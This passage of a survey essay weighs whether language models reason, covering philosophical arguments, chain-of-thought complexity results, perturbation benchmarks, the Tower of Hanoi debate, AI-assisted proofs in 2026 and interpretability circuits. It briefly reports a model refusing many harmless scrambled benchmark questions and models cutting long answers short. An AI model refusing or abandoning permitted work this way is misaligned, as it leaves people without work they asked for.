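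The comparison with evolution shows that a simple objective can lead to reasoning but doesn't guarantee it, since evolution also produced animals that don't reason, such as jellyfish. An objective can also prevent a system from learning something. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes an experiment in which networks had to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. In training, the network was shown the correct path up to each step it had to predict, so after the first step it could follow the only edge that led onwards. It never learned the difficult part, choosing the right branch at the start. The paper attributes this failure to the training method, not the transformer architecture. Critics need evidence of this kind, but this experiment covers only one task and one way of training.

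### Fragile behaviour and causal history

*Deflating Deflationism*, by the philosophers Alex Grzankowski, Geoff Keeling, Henry Shevlin and Winnie Street, examines two broader ways of arguing against attributing mental abilities to language models. One is called the robustness strategy. If a model solves a problem but fails when someone changes an irrelevant detail, its success is weaker evidence of a general ability.

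The four philosophers accept this kind of argument but think that critics apply it too quickly, because people also make systematic mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah. Models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a crash and a surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The intended answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Some models still gave this answer when the story was changed so that the mother died. Perhaps they matched the question too quickly to a familiar one, as people do with Moses.

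It is also unclear how different a test question must be from the training text to count as new, and how closely a model's mistakes must resemble human ones. The paper concludes that fragile behaviour can be evidence against a particular ability, and that a catastrophic pattern of errors would be strong evidence, but that fragile behaviour does not refute claims about models' minds in general.

Grzankowski, Keeling, Shevlin and Street call the other approach the etiological strategy. It appeals to how a model was trained or how it produces its output. In one version, the model has seen so many arguments in training that we don't need to suppose it reasons to explain its output. This works only if the explanation from training competes with the explanation from reasoning and is better. They doubt that the two compete. To predict the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore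 Socrates is", a model has to solve a small logic problem, and it might do so by reasoning. They also doubt that "it predicts the next token" is the better explanation. It is simpler, but it fits any output, so we can't use it to predict which problems a model will solve. The strategy works better against a model's reports of conscious experience, since training on human descriptions of experience could explain those reports completely.

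In another version of the argument, a model's history rules out the ability altogether. For example, a critic might claim that understanding requires a history of communicating with others. The critic then has to show both that this is true and that the model lacks such a history. The authors call the prospects for arguments of this kind "bleak", and conclude that neither strategy provides a decisive case against attributing mental states to language models.

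The defenders' two replies are in some tension. They prefer the hypothesis that a model has a general ability because that hypothesis predicts that the model will also succeed on related tasks. If they can explain each failure on those tasks as a human-like bias, the hypothesis loses much of this advantage. Defenders therefore need to say in advance which failures would change their minds.

### Appearing to reason and simulating reasoning

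Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, focus on abduction, which is reasoning from an effect to a likely cause, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. They argue that language models generate text stochastically and only appear to reason abductively. In their example, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The chatbot suggests a weak battery or thickened oil, and adds that "based on your description" the battery is more likely. The user has described almost nothing, and on their account the model adds the phrase because people often end explanations that way. The model produces plausible hypotheses but does not check them against the world, whereas a human reasoner would test them or admit that she needed more information.

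This is a fair warning about a single answer from a model without tools. It is less convincing as a general argument, because Floridi and colleagues interpret both success and failure as evidence for their view. They suggest that a model that does better than people met many similar problems in training, and they take a model's failure on a changed version of a problem to show that it never understood. The first suggestion is hard to extend to the famous open problem that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026. Nobody had found a solution before, so the training text cannot have contained one, although it may have contained the methods. To the objection that newer models work through problems step by step, they answer that such a model still completes tokens and uses the hidden text as a scratchpad. That is true, but it doesn't explain how the model selects each token, so their reply is an example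 of the redescription fallacy.

Hendrik Kempt, a philosopher, and Alon Lavie, a computer scientist, reach the opposite conclusion in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning*. They think "stochastic parrot" suited earlier models but not those that write out a step, test it and correct it, because a parrot gains no information from its own utterances. They define reasoning as solving problems or producing new information through one's own intellectual capacity. They argue that it can be purely behavioural, since people learn many ways of reasoning by imitating others before they grasp the principles. They concede that simulated reasoning is brittle and lacks grounding in experience, and that one wrong step can spoil everything after it.

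Whether a simulation is the real thing depends on what it simulates. A simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, as the philosopher John Searle observed in 1980, but a simulated addition gives the actual sum. For Boghossian, simulated reasoning is not real reasoning, because an imitation of someone's written steps leaves out the fact that she took the premises to support the conclusion. On Buckner's account, it is real reasoning, provided that the model uses a flexible general procedure. Kempt and Lavie need a similar condition, because behaviour alone would also qualify Ned Block's imaginary machine, which converses by looking up stored replies. If the words "one's own intellectual capacity" exclude that machine, then reasoning is not purely a matter of behaviour.

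### What writing intermediate steps adds

Mathematical results suggest that writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer solve problems it could not solve in a single pass. Suppose a model reads a list of instructions for rearranging five cups, such as "swap the first and third cups", and must give the final arrangement. The number of successive operations in one pass does not grow with the length of the list. Without intermediate steps, transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which contains what circuits of a fixed depth can compute. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives rearranging five items as an example of a problem that researchers widely believe is outside this class. If the model writes down the arrangement after every instruction, each pass only has to update the latest arrangement.

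Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out how much such steps add. They treat the model as a function f that maps a text to its next token. The text after k + 1 steps is then

fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)),

where the dot means "followed by". The extra power depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, n:

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
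|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Slightly more at best: only problems solvable with very little memory |
| Proportional to n | Anything that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the cups |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of steps. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. In the proof, each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine. The transformer adds up the recorded movements to find the machine's current position on the tape, then looks back to what the machine last wrote there.

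A Turing machine can run a theorem prover, so a system that only outputs the next token can apply rules of logic. Predicting text is therefore compatible with following such rules. Højer accepts that chain of thought makes models more powerful, but objects that they are still optimised to produce the most likely token. But the mathematics shows that producing the next token can itself be a step in a logical derivation.

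The results apply to idealised transformers with a slightly modified design and numerical precision that increases with the length of the text, and some depend on unproved but widely accepted conjectures. A real model also has a finite context, just as a real computer has a finite memory, and a problem may require too many steps to be practical. Most importantly, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them.

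## What do success and failure on problems show about reasoning?

A transformer with suitable weights could carry out a logical derivation, but training may not produce such weights. Researchers have mostly tried to find out what training does produce by giving models problems and looking at their answers.

### Changing what should not matter

A variation test changes the names or numbers in a problem, or adds an irrelevant detail, and checks whether accuracy falls. A general procedure should work equally well on both versions. If accuracy falls and the new version is no harder, something else, such as memory of published answers, probably contributed to the original score.

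*Can Large Language Models Reason?* describes a test of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Researchers asked GPT-4 what short programs would print in the programming language Python, where list positions start at 0, and then in an invented language that was identical except that positions started at 1. GPT-4 was much less accurate on the invented language, to which a human programmer could presumably adapt easily. Its scores on altered tasks were still often above chance, and the researchers concluded that memorisation and reasoning can coexist in one system.

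Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, ran the best-known variation test. They took 100 school arithmetic problems from a popular benchmark, GSM8K, replaced the names and numbers with blanks, and generated 50 new versions of each. They also made versions with extra conditions and versions with a detail that had no bearing on the answer. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the 25 models:

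| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Extra conditions make a problem harder, so lower scores in that column are weak evidence of memorisation, but an irrelevant detail shouldn't make the calculation harder. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

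Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solution steps from their training text instead of reasoning logically. Another possibility is that the models had learned, correctly, that every number in a school problem usually matters. The team partly tested this by first showing two small models eight worked examples in which the right answer ignored a detail, and neither model improved. Some mistakes are also hard to explain as misreadings of the question. When a problem included the current prices of some school supplies and the fact that prices had been 10% lower the year before, o1-preview took 10% off the current prices.

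The smaller falls that followed a change of names and numbers turned out to be less secure. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the models. Their statistical model was

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bV + cγ + u,

where p is the probability of a correct answer, V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and u allows some problems to be harder than others. The term γ adds up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the question. For the kiwi problem it is log 44 + log 58, or about 3.4, and it would be 5.4 if Oliver had picked 440 and 580. The coefficient b then measures the effect of the new version apart from the size of its numbers.

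Without γ, the effect was statistically significant in only 8 of the 20 models. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, and after accounting for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of those eight. One model, phi-2, no longer had trouble when it could write a program to do the arithmetic. For two others, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. These results don't show that the other models were unaffected, because with only 100 original problems, a real fall can easily fail to reach statistical significance. The re-test also left out problems with irrelevant details, where the falls were largest.

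Newer models handle irrelevant context much better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) added such context to the same 100 problems, and performance collapsed only for GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Since the problems have been public for years, training on similar ones may account for part of the improvement.

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used harder problems from an American mathematics competition for school students. They scrambled the text in 13 ways, for example by reversing the words or writing them back and forth across a grid, and told the models how to undo most of the changes. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while two smaller models with public weights lost about half. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer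 many of the scrambled questions. On one set of problems, Gemini got 99% right when the text ran along the rows of the grid and 65% when it ran along the columns. The mathematics was the same, so the gap resembles the trouble models have with the letters in "strawberry" more than a failure of inference.

Other changes still lower leading models' accuracy, and *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples from altered olympiad-style problems. Experts made some of the changes by exploiting mathematical conventions or unstated assumptions. These are selected examples, not an average, but they show that even strong models don't handle every harmless change correctly.

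### The Illusion of Thinking

A general procedure should also work on larger versions of a problem. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this with four puzzles whose size they could control. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping coloured checkers along a line and rearranging stacks of blocks.

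Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with versions that did not write long chains of thought. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Both solved almost none of the large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less, although they were well under their output limit. Giving the models the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle made little difference. Claude almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed on a River Crossing puzzle that needed only 11, perhaps because River Crossing is rarer on the web. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

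Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiment because some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), N pairs can cross in a boat for k people only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. A boat for three can therefore get at most five pairs across, but the experiment included larger groups and counted every answer for them as a failure. This objection is correct, but Claude also failed a solvable puzzle, with three pairs and a boat for two.

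Lawsen also argued that the models ran into limits on the length of their answers. At about ten tokens per move, a solution takes roughly 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so the limit of 64,000 would allow 12 disks but not 13. But the models began to fail at around eight disks, which takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepted this and suggested that models cut long answers short, citing one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some incomplete answers, but not the illegal moves that Shojaee and colleagues found in others.

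Lawsen asked models for a program that would print the moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and several wrote a correct one. He ran few trials, and the models could have remembered the program, since the puzzle is a standard programming exercise. Still, his result shows that a model may be able to state a method that it cannot carry out move by move.

Small random errors can also produce what looks like a sudden collapse. If each move is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of m correct moves in a row is pᵐ. With p = 0.99, a model completes 31 moves 73% of the time, 255 moves 8% of the time and 1,023 moves almost never. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that a similar explanation fitted the fall in accuracy on a Tower of Hanoi whose disks were randomly labelled so that models could not recite a familiar solution. But in the original experiment,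 Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and went wrong before move 50 with twelve, which a constant error rate would not predict.

Later models got further before failing. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro solved larger puzzles than older models, though models still failed sooner at swapping checkers than at the Tower of Hanoi. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro did well at stacking blocks even when the experimenters disguised the problem. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built from language models that completed more than a million steps without a mistake, although the whole system achieved this, rather than a single model working alone.

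Very long problems remain difficult without tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two leading models, Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8, on a task with adjustable depth. Without tools, they answered 16 of 20 questions correctly at a depth of 15, but only 1 of 200 at a depth of 255. With tools for running code, accuracy at a depth of 255 was 88%.

Shojaee and colleagues showed that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a known procedure over many steps. Their critics showed that a model could fail in this way and still have the procedure, just as a person who understands long multiplication can slip when multiplying numbers with hundreds of digits. The experiment therefore measured the models' performance but left their competence in dispute.

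### Believable conclusions

People don't apply logic equally well to every subject either. Consider two arguments:

- All mammals can walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore, whales can walk.
- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers.

The argument about whales is valid, because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were. The argument about roses is invalid, because many things that need water are not flowers. But people tend to reject arguments like the one about whales and accept arguments like the one about roses, since they judge partly by whether they believe the conclusion. Psychologists call this a content effect.

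*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compared people with language models on three tasks. Both did well at judging whether one sentence followed from another, and content made little difference. Content strongly affected both on syllogisms, which are two-premise arguments like those above. The hardest task was the Wason selection task, in which someone sees four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7 and has to choose which to turn over to test the rule "if a card has D on one side, it has 3 on the other". The right cards are D and 7, but many people choose 3. Realistic rules make the task easier. The models were generally more accurate than the people on this task, and content affected them even more. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites later work that found the same bias in models across a range of logical rules.

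People reason despite having this bias, so the bias doesn't prove that a system isn't reasoning. But making the same mistakes as people isn't evidence of reasoning either. A model could have picked up the bias from text written by people, or learned that the sentence after "therefore" is usually true. Cases where belief doesn't help are more informative. When the syllogisms used nonsense words, both people and models still showed some sensitivity to logical structure, which a system that judged only by believability could not do. The evidence on grammatical agreement was similarly mixed.

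People can also often set their beliefs aside if they have time and a reason to. If a model could do the same when told to ignore whether the conclusion was true, that would be better evidence of a general procedure than if it only made the same mistakes as people. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could then describe the bias as interference with a logical rule, rather than a sign that there was no rule.

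### The mathematics of 2026

Models have failed on school problems, but in 2026 AI systems also solved research problems in mathematics. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that in June the best model still solved only 6 of 10 previously unseen research problems in a test called First Proof. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely efficient methods can approximate the best solutions to certain problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. OpenAI released hundreds of other results the same day, many with versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

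On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several checking programs. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) points out that such programs do not establish that the theorem in the code is the one people meant. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the work as a proof of the classical conjecture.

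As with the open problem that an OpenAI model solved in May, the models cannot have retrieved these proofs from their training text. Even if they drew on known lemmas and methods, they had to find a combination that worked. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that people had named this problem in advance, more often than any other, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. That makes it difficult to argue that AI succeeds only on famous problems that happen to suit it.

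One remaining explanation is search and checking, where a model proposes many steps and a program throws out the bad ones. This fits some results better than others. In July 2026, AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when maps defined by polynomials can be reversed. In Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg says this mostly shows there are "a lot of polynomials" and considers it a much smaller achievement than a proof would have been.

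Checking steps is not enough to find a long proof, because a valid step can be useless. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps, with ten valid options at each. A checker would accept all 10¹⁰⁰ sequences, but hardly any would end at the theorem. Something has to choose promising steps. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge did part of the choosing. By his own account, he guided the search from a simpler setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. OpenAI's October results depended less on such guidance, since its model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, and solved or made progress on 372.

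The other explanation is that the models use very broad patterns. Whether this is an alternative to reasoning depends on the pattern. A memorised phrase cannot prove a new theorem, but a pattern such as "To show that nothing has a certain property, suppose that something does and derive a contradiction" could be part of a new proof. This pattern works for any subject matter, so applying it is a non-content-specific computation in Shea's sense. Applying such patterns is also a good part of what mathematicians do. The proofs are therefore strong evidence of reasoning on Buckner's account, which requires flexible general procedures. They are much weaker evidence of a built-in logical rule, and almost no evidence that the model takes its premises to support its conclusion.

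### Does a proof have to give people understanding?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (December 2026), the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand. For most of history, they write, a mathematician could prove a theorem only by grasping the ideas that make it true. Other mathematicians could then grasp those ideas and check the argument themselves, without having to trust anyone. But a computer can check a formal proof even if nobody understands it. Romero (2026) recounts in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but after more than 250,000 pages gave up on what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

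This is a serious point about the value of mathematics, but it has less to do with whether the model reasoned. Mathematicians who want to know why the primes behave as they do may get little use from 17 million lines of code, even though the code establishes that the hypothesis is true. If someone found a clear 50-page version of the argument next year, people would then understand the proof, but the way Alpöge and Claude found it in 2026 would be the same. So we can't determine whether the process that produced a proof was reasoning by asking whether people can follow the proof.

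De Toffoli and Duede's point matters more on Brandom's account, where reasoning includes giving other people reasons that they can assess. The Lean code contains a justification for any step that someone challenges, but no person could take in the whole argument. The length of a proof may also bear on whether the model understands it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard tells Fortune (2026) that to understand something is to "make it fit in your brain", well enough to work out the result again from the idea. He knows without calculating that 131 times 137 isn't four million, because the product of two odd numbers is odd. If a model could prove a result only at enormous length, and could never briefly explain why the proof works, this would be some evidence that it lacked this kind of understanding, though it could still have inferred each step from earlier ones.

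### Judging research

Models that prove hard theorems can be poor at deciding which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in *TASTE* (August 2026) by showing models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored close to chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

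The test has only 92 pairs, so a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 runs out of 20, and a score of 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The experts' judgements are also uncertain, since people agree with them only about three-quarters of the time. Even so, there is no sign that progress in mathematics has brought similar progress in choosing the better proposal. We would expect this if much of the progress in mathematics comes from checking. Developers can reward a model for a proof that passes a checker, and a model with access to a checker can discard its failed attempts, but there is no comparable way to check which of two proposals is better.

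A model can also be strong in one ability and weak in another on the same kind of problem. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) tested seven models on four benchmarks. More accurate models also tended to give the same answers after a question was reworded, but neither accuracy nor this consistency was significantly related to how rarely a model's written steps contradicted each other. A program looked for the contradictions, and such programs' results match human judgments only moderately well, so the contradiction results are weaker evidence than the accuracy scores.

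Someone can reason well in one area and badly in another. A strong chess player may be bad at choosing investments, but we would still say she is reasoning when she plays chess. None of the accounts of reasoning described earlier requires equal skill in every area. Shea's distinction requires a procedure to work whatever the contents are, but a procedure for proving theorems can meet that requirement without helping to compare research proposals, which also takes knowledge of the field and a sense of what is likely to matter. Poor results on *TASTE* are therefore a reason not to infer good judgement from good mathematics, but they don't show that the mathematics involved no reasoning.

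## Does the computation inside a model follow rules of inference?

A model that gives correct answers may be using a general procedure or a large stock of shortcuts. Researchers try to tell which by finding the circuit, the subset of the network's components that produces a given behaviour. They have found the clearest general procedures in small networks trained on one formal task, while the circuits in general language models are messier.

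### Following a chain of variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer with 37.8 million parameters to find the values of variables in short programs. If a program contains the lines "a = 5", "b = a" and "c = b" and ends by asking for c, the transformer should output 5. The actual programs had 17 lines, some of which formed irrelevant chains, and the answer could be up to four steps away. The transformer was right on more than 99.9% of programs it had not seen in training.

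The network passes the value along the chain using attention heads, the units within each layer that copy information from one token to another. Heads in the middle layers copy the 5 to the "a" in "b = a". Heads in slightly later layers then copy it to the "b" in "c = b". Near the end, the network matches the "c" in the question to "c = b", and heads in the last layers copy the 5 to the final token, where the answer appears.

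To trace this route, Wu and colleagues also ran the network on a copy of each program with a different starting number, such as 8. They then reran the original program, replacing the activations at one token and layer with those from the copy. If the answer changed from 5 to 8, the value was passing through that point. One head took part in both the second and third steps of a chain, so the network reused some of its machinery across steps. The activations also had separate directions for numbers and for variable names. Swapping only the number directions produced the predicted answer 92% of the time, and swapping only the name directions produced it 87% of the time.

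For the first 800 training steps, the network learned only that the answer was a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. It then began to pick the number on the first or second line, which was often correct because long chains tended to start early, and its accuracy rose to 56%. The general procedure developed later and raised accuracy above 99%. When the answer is on the first line, the finished network still mostly uses the shortcut of sending that number straight to the final token, and the general procedure overrides it when the shortcut would give the wrong answer.

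Millière and Buckner call this a clear case of non-content-specific computation, since the procedure doesn't depend on which letters and digits the program contains. But it may not work for chains of every length, because the training and test programs both had chains of one to four steps, and the interventions had weaker effects towards the far end of the longer chains.

General language models have a related ability. Wu and colleagues describe experiments in which models from the Pythia and LLaMA families linked an entity to its attribute by adding matching "binding" vectors to the activations for both. Researchers could transplant these vectors from one task to another, so the vectors are not tied to particular contents either.

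### Modular addition

Other networks drop their early solution. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, like hours on a clock. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. Much later in training, it began to get new ones right too. This delayed improvement is called grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before a vacation.

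Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network turns each number into an angle. It represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/113, and does the same for b. It then uses the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine to add the angles. Finally, it scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum. Angles suit this task because going past a full circle brings you back to the start, just as going past 112 does. The network uses several values of w at once, which makes the correct answer stand out more.

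The new method formed gradually while the network was still relying on memorised answers, which then faded. Beckmann and Queloz add that networks usually become simpler during this change, as measured by how briefly they can be described. The method works for any pair of numbers, so it is non-content-specific. But it is not a bare inferential transition, because its rule is arithmetical rather than logical and an angle has no sentence-like parts.

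### A circuit for syllogisms

A general model learns from text in which arguments come mixed with facts and opinions. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for the circuit that GPT-2 Medium, a general model with 345 million parameters, uses to complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They compared the probabilities of C and B, and found four stages:

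1. Early heads favour B, because B followed "A are" the last time those words appeared.
2. Other heads pick up the fact that B occurs in both premises.
3. A head in a middle layer lowers the score of the repeated term, B.
4. Later heads carry C to the final position, and C comes out ahead.

When Kim and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside this circuit with its average, the circuit alone restored the model's preference for C. Removing the circuit weakened the preference. They got similar results with numbers instead of letters, and with "Each … is" instead of "All … are".

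Kim and colleagues then replaced the letters with real words. In "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are", the right completion is "blond", although the second premise is false. The model still needed the circuit for arguments like this, but the circuit alone no longer restored its full preference for the right word. They attribute this to other heads that carry knowledge about the world. In another test, they changed only the subject of the argument, which should not affect the choice between the other two terms. This barely changed the model's preference for the right answer with letters, but noticeably weakened it with real words.

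Beliefs could interfere with a logical rule too, but the rule in this circuit probably isn't logical. Suppressing the repeated term gives the right answer here, but it would also give C for "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", where C doesn't follow. The study used only valid forms of argument, so it cannot show whether the model treats the two cases differently. Even on these forms, the model's accuracy ranged from 4% to 84%, and the four forms on which it did best contain no negation. Kim and colleagues describe the circuit as a way of correcting an error and deny that it applies abstract logical principles.

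The same pattern of suppression appeared in several other general models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, though in Qwen it happened at a different token. There is also evidence from larger models. *A Implies B* (2024) examined how Mistral-7B and Gemma-2 use "if" statements, and found that different heads locate the relevant rule, move information, process it and choose the answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the computation is organised on common principles across different logical structures, argument lengths and model families. This makes it more likely that general models have a general procedure for such problems, though not necessarily a logical one.

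### Two-step recall and addition in Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a general model that Anthropic released in 2024. The circuits were made of "features", patterns of activity that they labelled by looking at the texts in which each one appears. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A shortcut that bypassed the Texas features also contributed.

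Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the model used the Texas step by suppressing the Texas features and activating features for California, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised "Austin" as the ending of a sentence about Dallas, this change should not have made it name California's capital.

Each link in this chain is a learned fact about a particular thing, such as that Dallas is in Texas. The way the links combine is more general, since the second step can use whatever state the first one supplies. The chain is therefore a good candidate for reasoning on Buckner's undemanding account, but it is not evidence of a logical rule.

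The model added numbers in a less familiar way. For 36 + 59, one set of features estimated that the sum was near 92, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This account came after the answer, so it was not a chain of thought. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add by a separate process, so its description need not match its method.

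The model also uses parts of this method in text that isn't written as a sum. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

### A bag of heuristics

The most direct evidence against general rules comes from another study of arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four general models, including two versions of Llama 3, on problems such as "226 − 68 =". They measured how much of a model's behaviour a circuit explains with the formula

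F = (s(circuit) − s(nothing)) / (s(whole model) − s(nothing)),

where s is the score of the correct answer when only the part in brackets works normally and everything else is held at its average. In the smaller Llama 3, the circuit for arithmetic had an F of 0.96, so it explained almost everything.

Most of the important neurons in that circuit responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, while others responded to even numbers or to two equal numbers. Each neuron slightly raised the scores of some answers, and the correct answer usually ended up with the highest total. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern from 95% to an average of 66%, and had less effect on other problems. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". In Pythia, whose developers saved copies throughout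 training, the heuristics built up gradually, and there was no sign of a general algorithm replacing them.

Other experiments have found more orderly computation. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that general models represent numbers as points on a helix and add a and b by manipulating their helices. This resembles the method in Nanda's small network, with an extra dimension for the size of the number. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) argues that models treat the carry in a long sum as a continuous quantity and round it with some error. That would explain why mistakes in ten-digit sums tend to be off by one.

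*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) is more sceptical. Probes can detect the carry in a model's activations during addition, but the work the paper reviews had not shown that the model uses this information. The known circuits may therefore be only an incidental part of how models add.

### Could enough heuristics amount to a rule?

Every method of addition relies on something memorised. A child who adds in columns knows by heart that 6 and 9 make 15. So a model that uses memorised facts may still be following a rule, depending on how it combines them.

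Suppose one group of neurons always computed the remainder when a sum is divided by 7, another the remainder for 11, and a third the remainder for 13. No single remainder would identify the sum, but the three together would identify any sum from 0 to 1,000, because 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001. This bag of heuristics would be a complete method of addition within that range.

The heuristics in Llama 3 are less dependable. Some neurons don't activate on problems that fit their pattern, and the model tends to make mistakes when the neurons' combined support for the right answer is too weak. The problems used only numbers up to 1,000, each of which Llama 3 reads as a single token. A rule for addition should also work on longer numbers, but a collection of patterns for numbers up to 1,000 would not. Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model that reads one digit at a time might have learned a different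 method.

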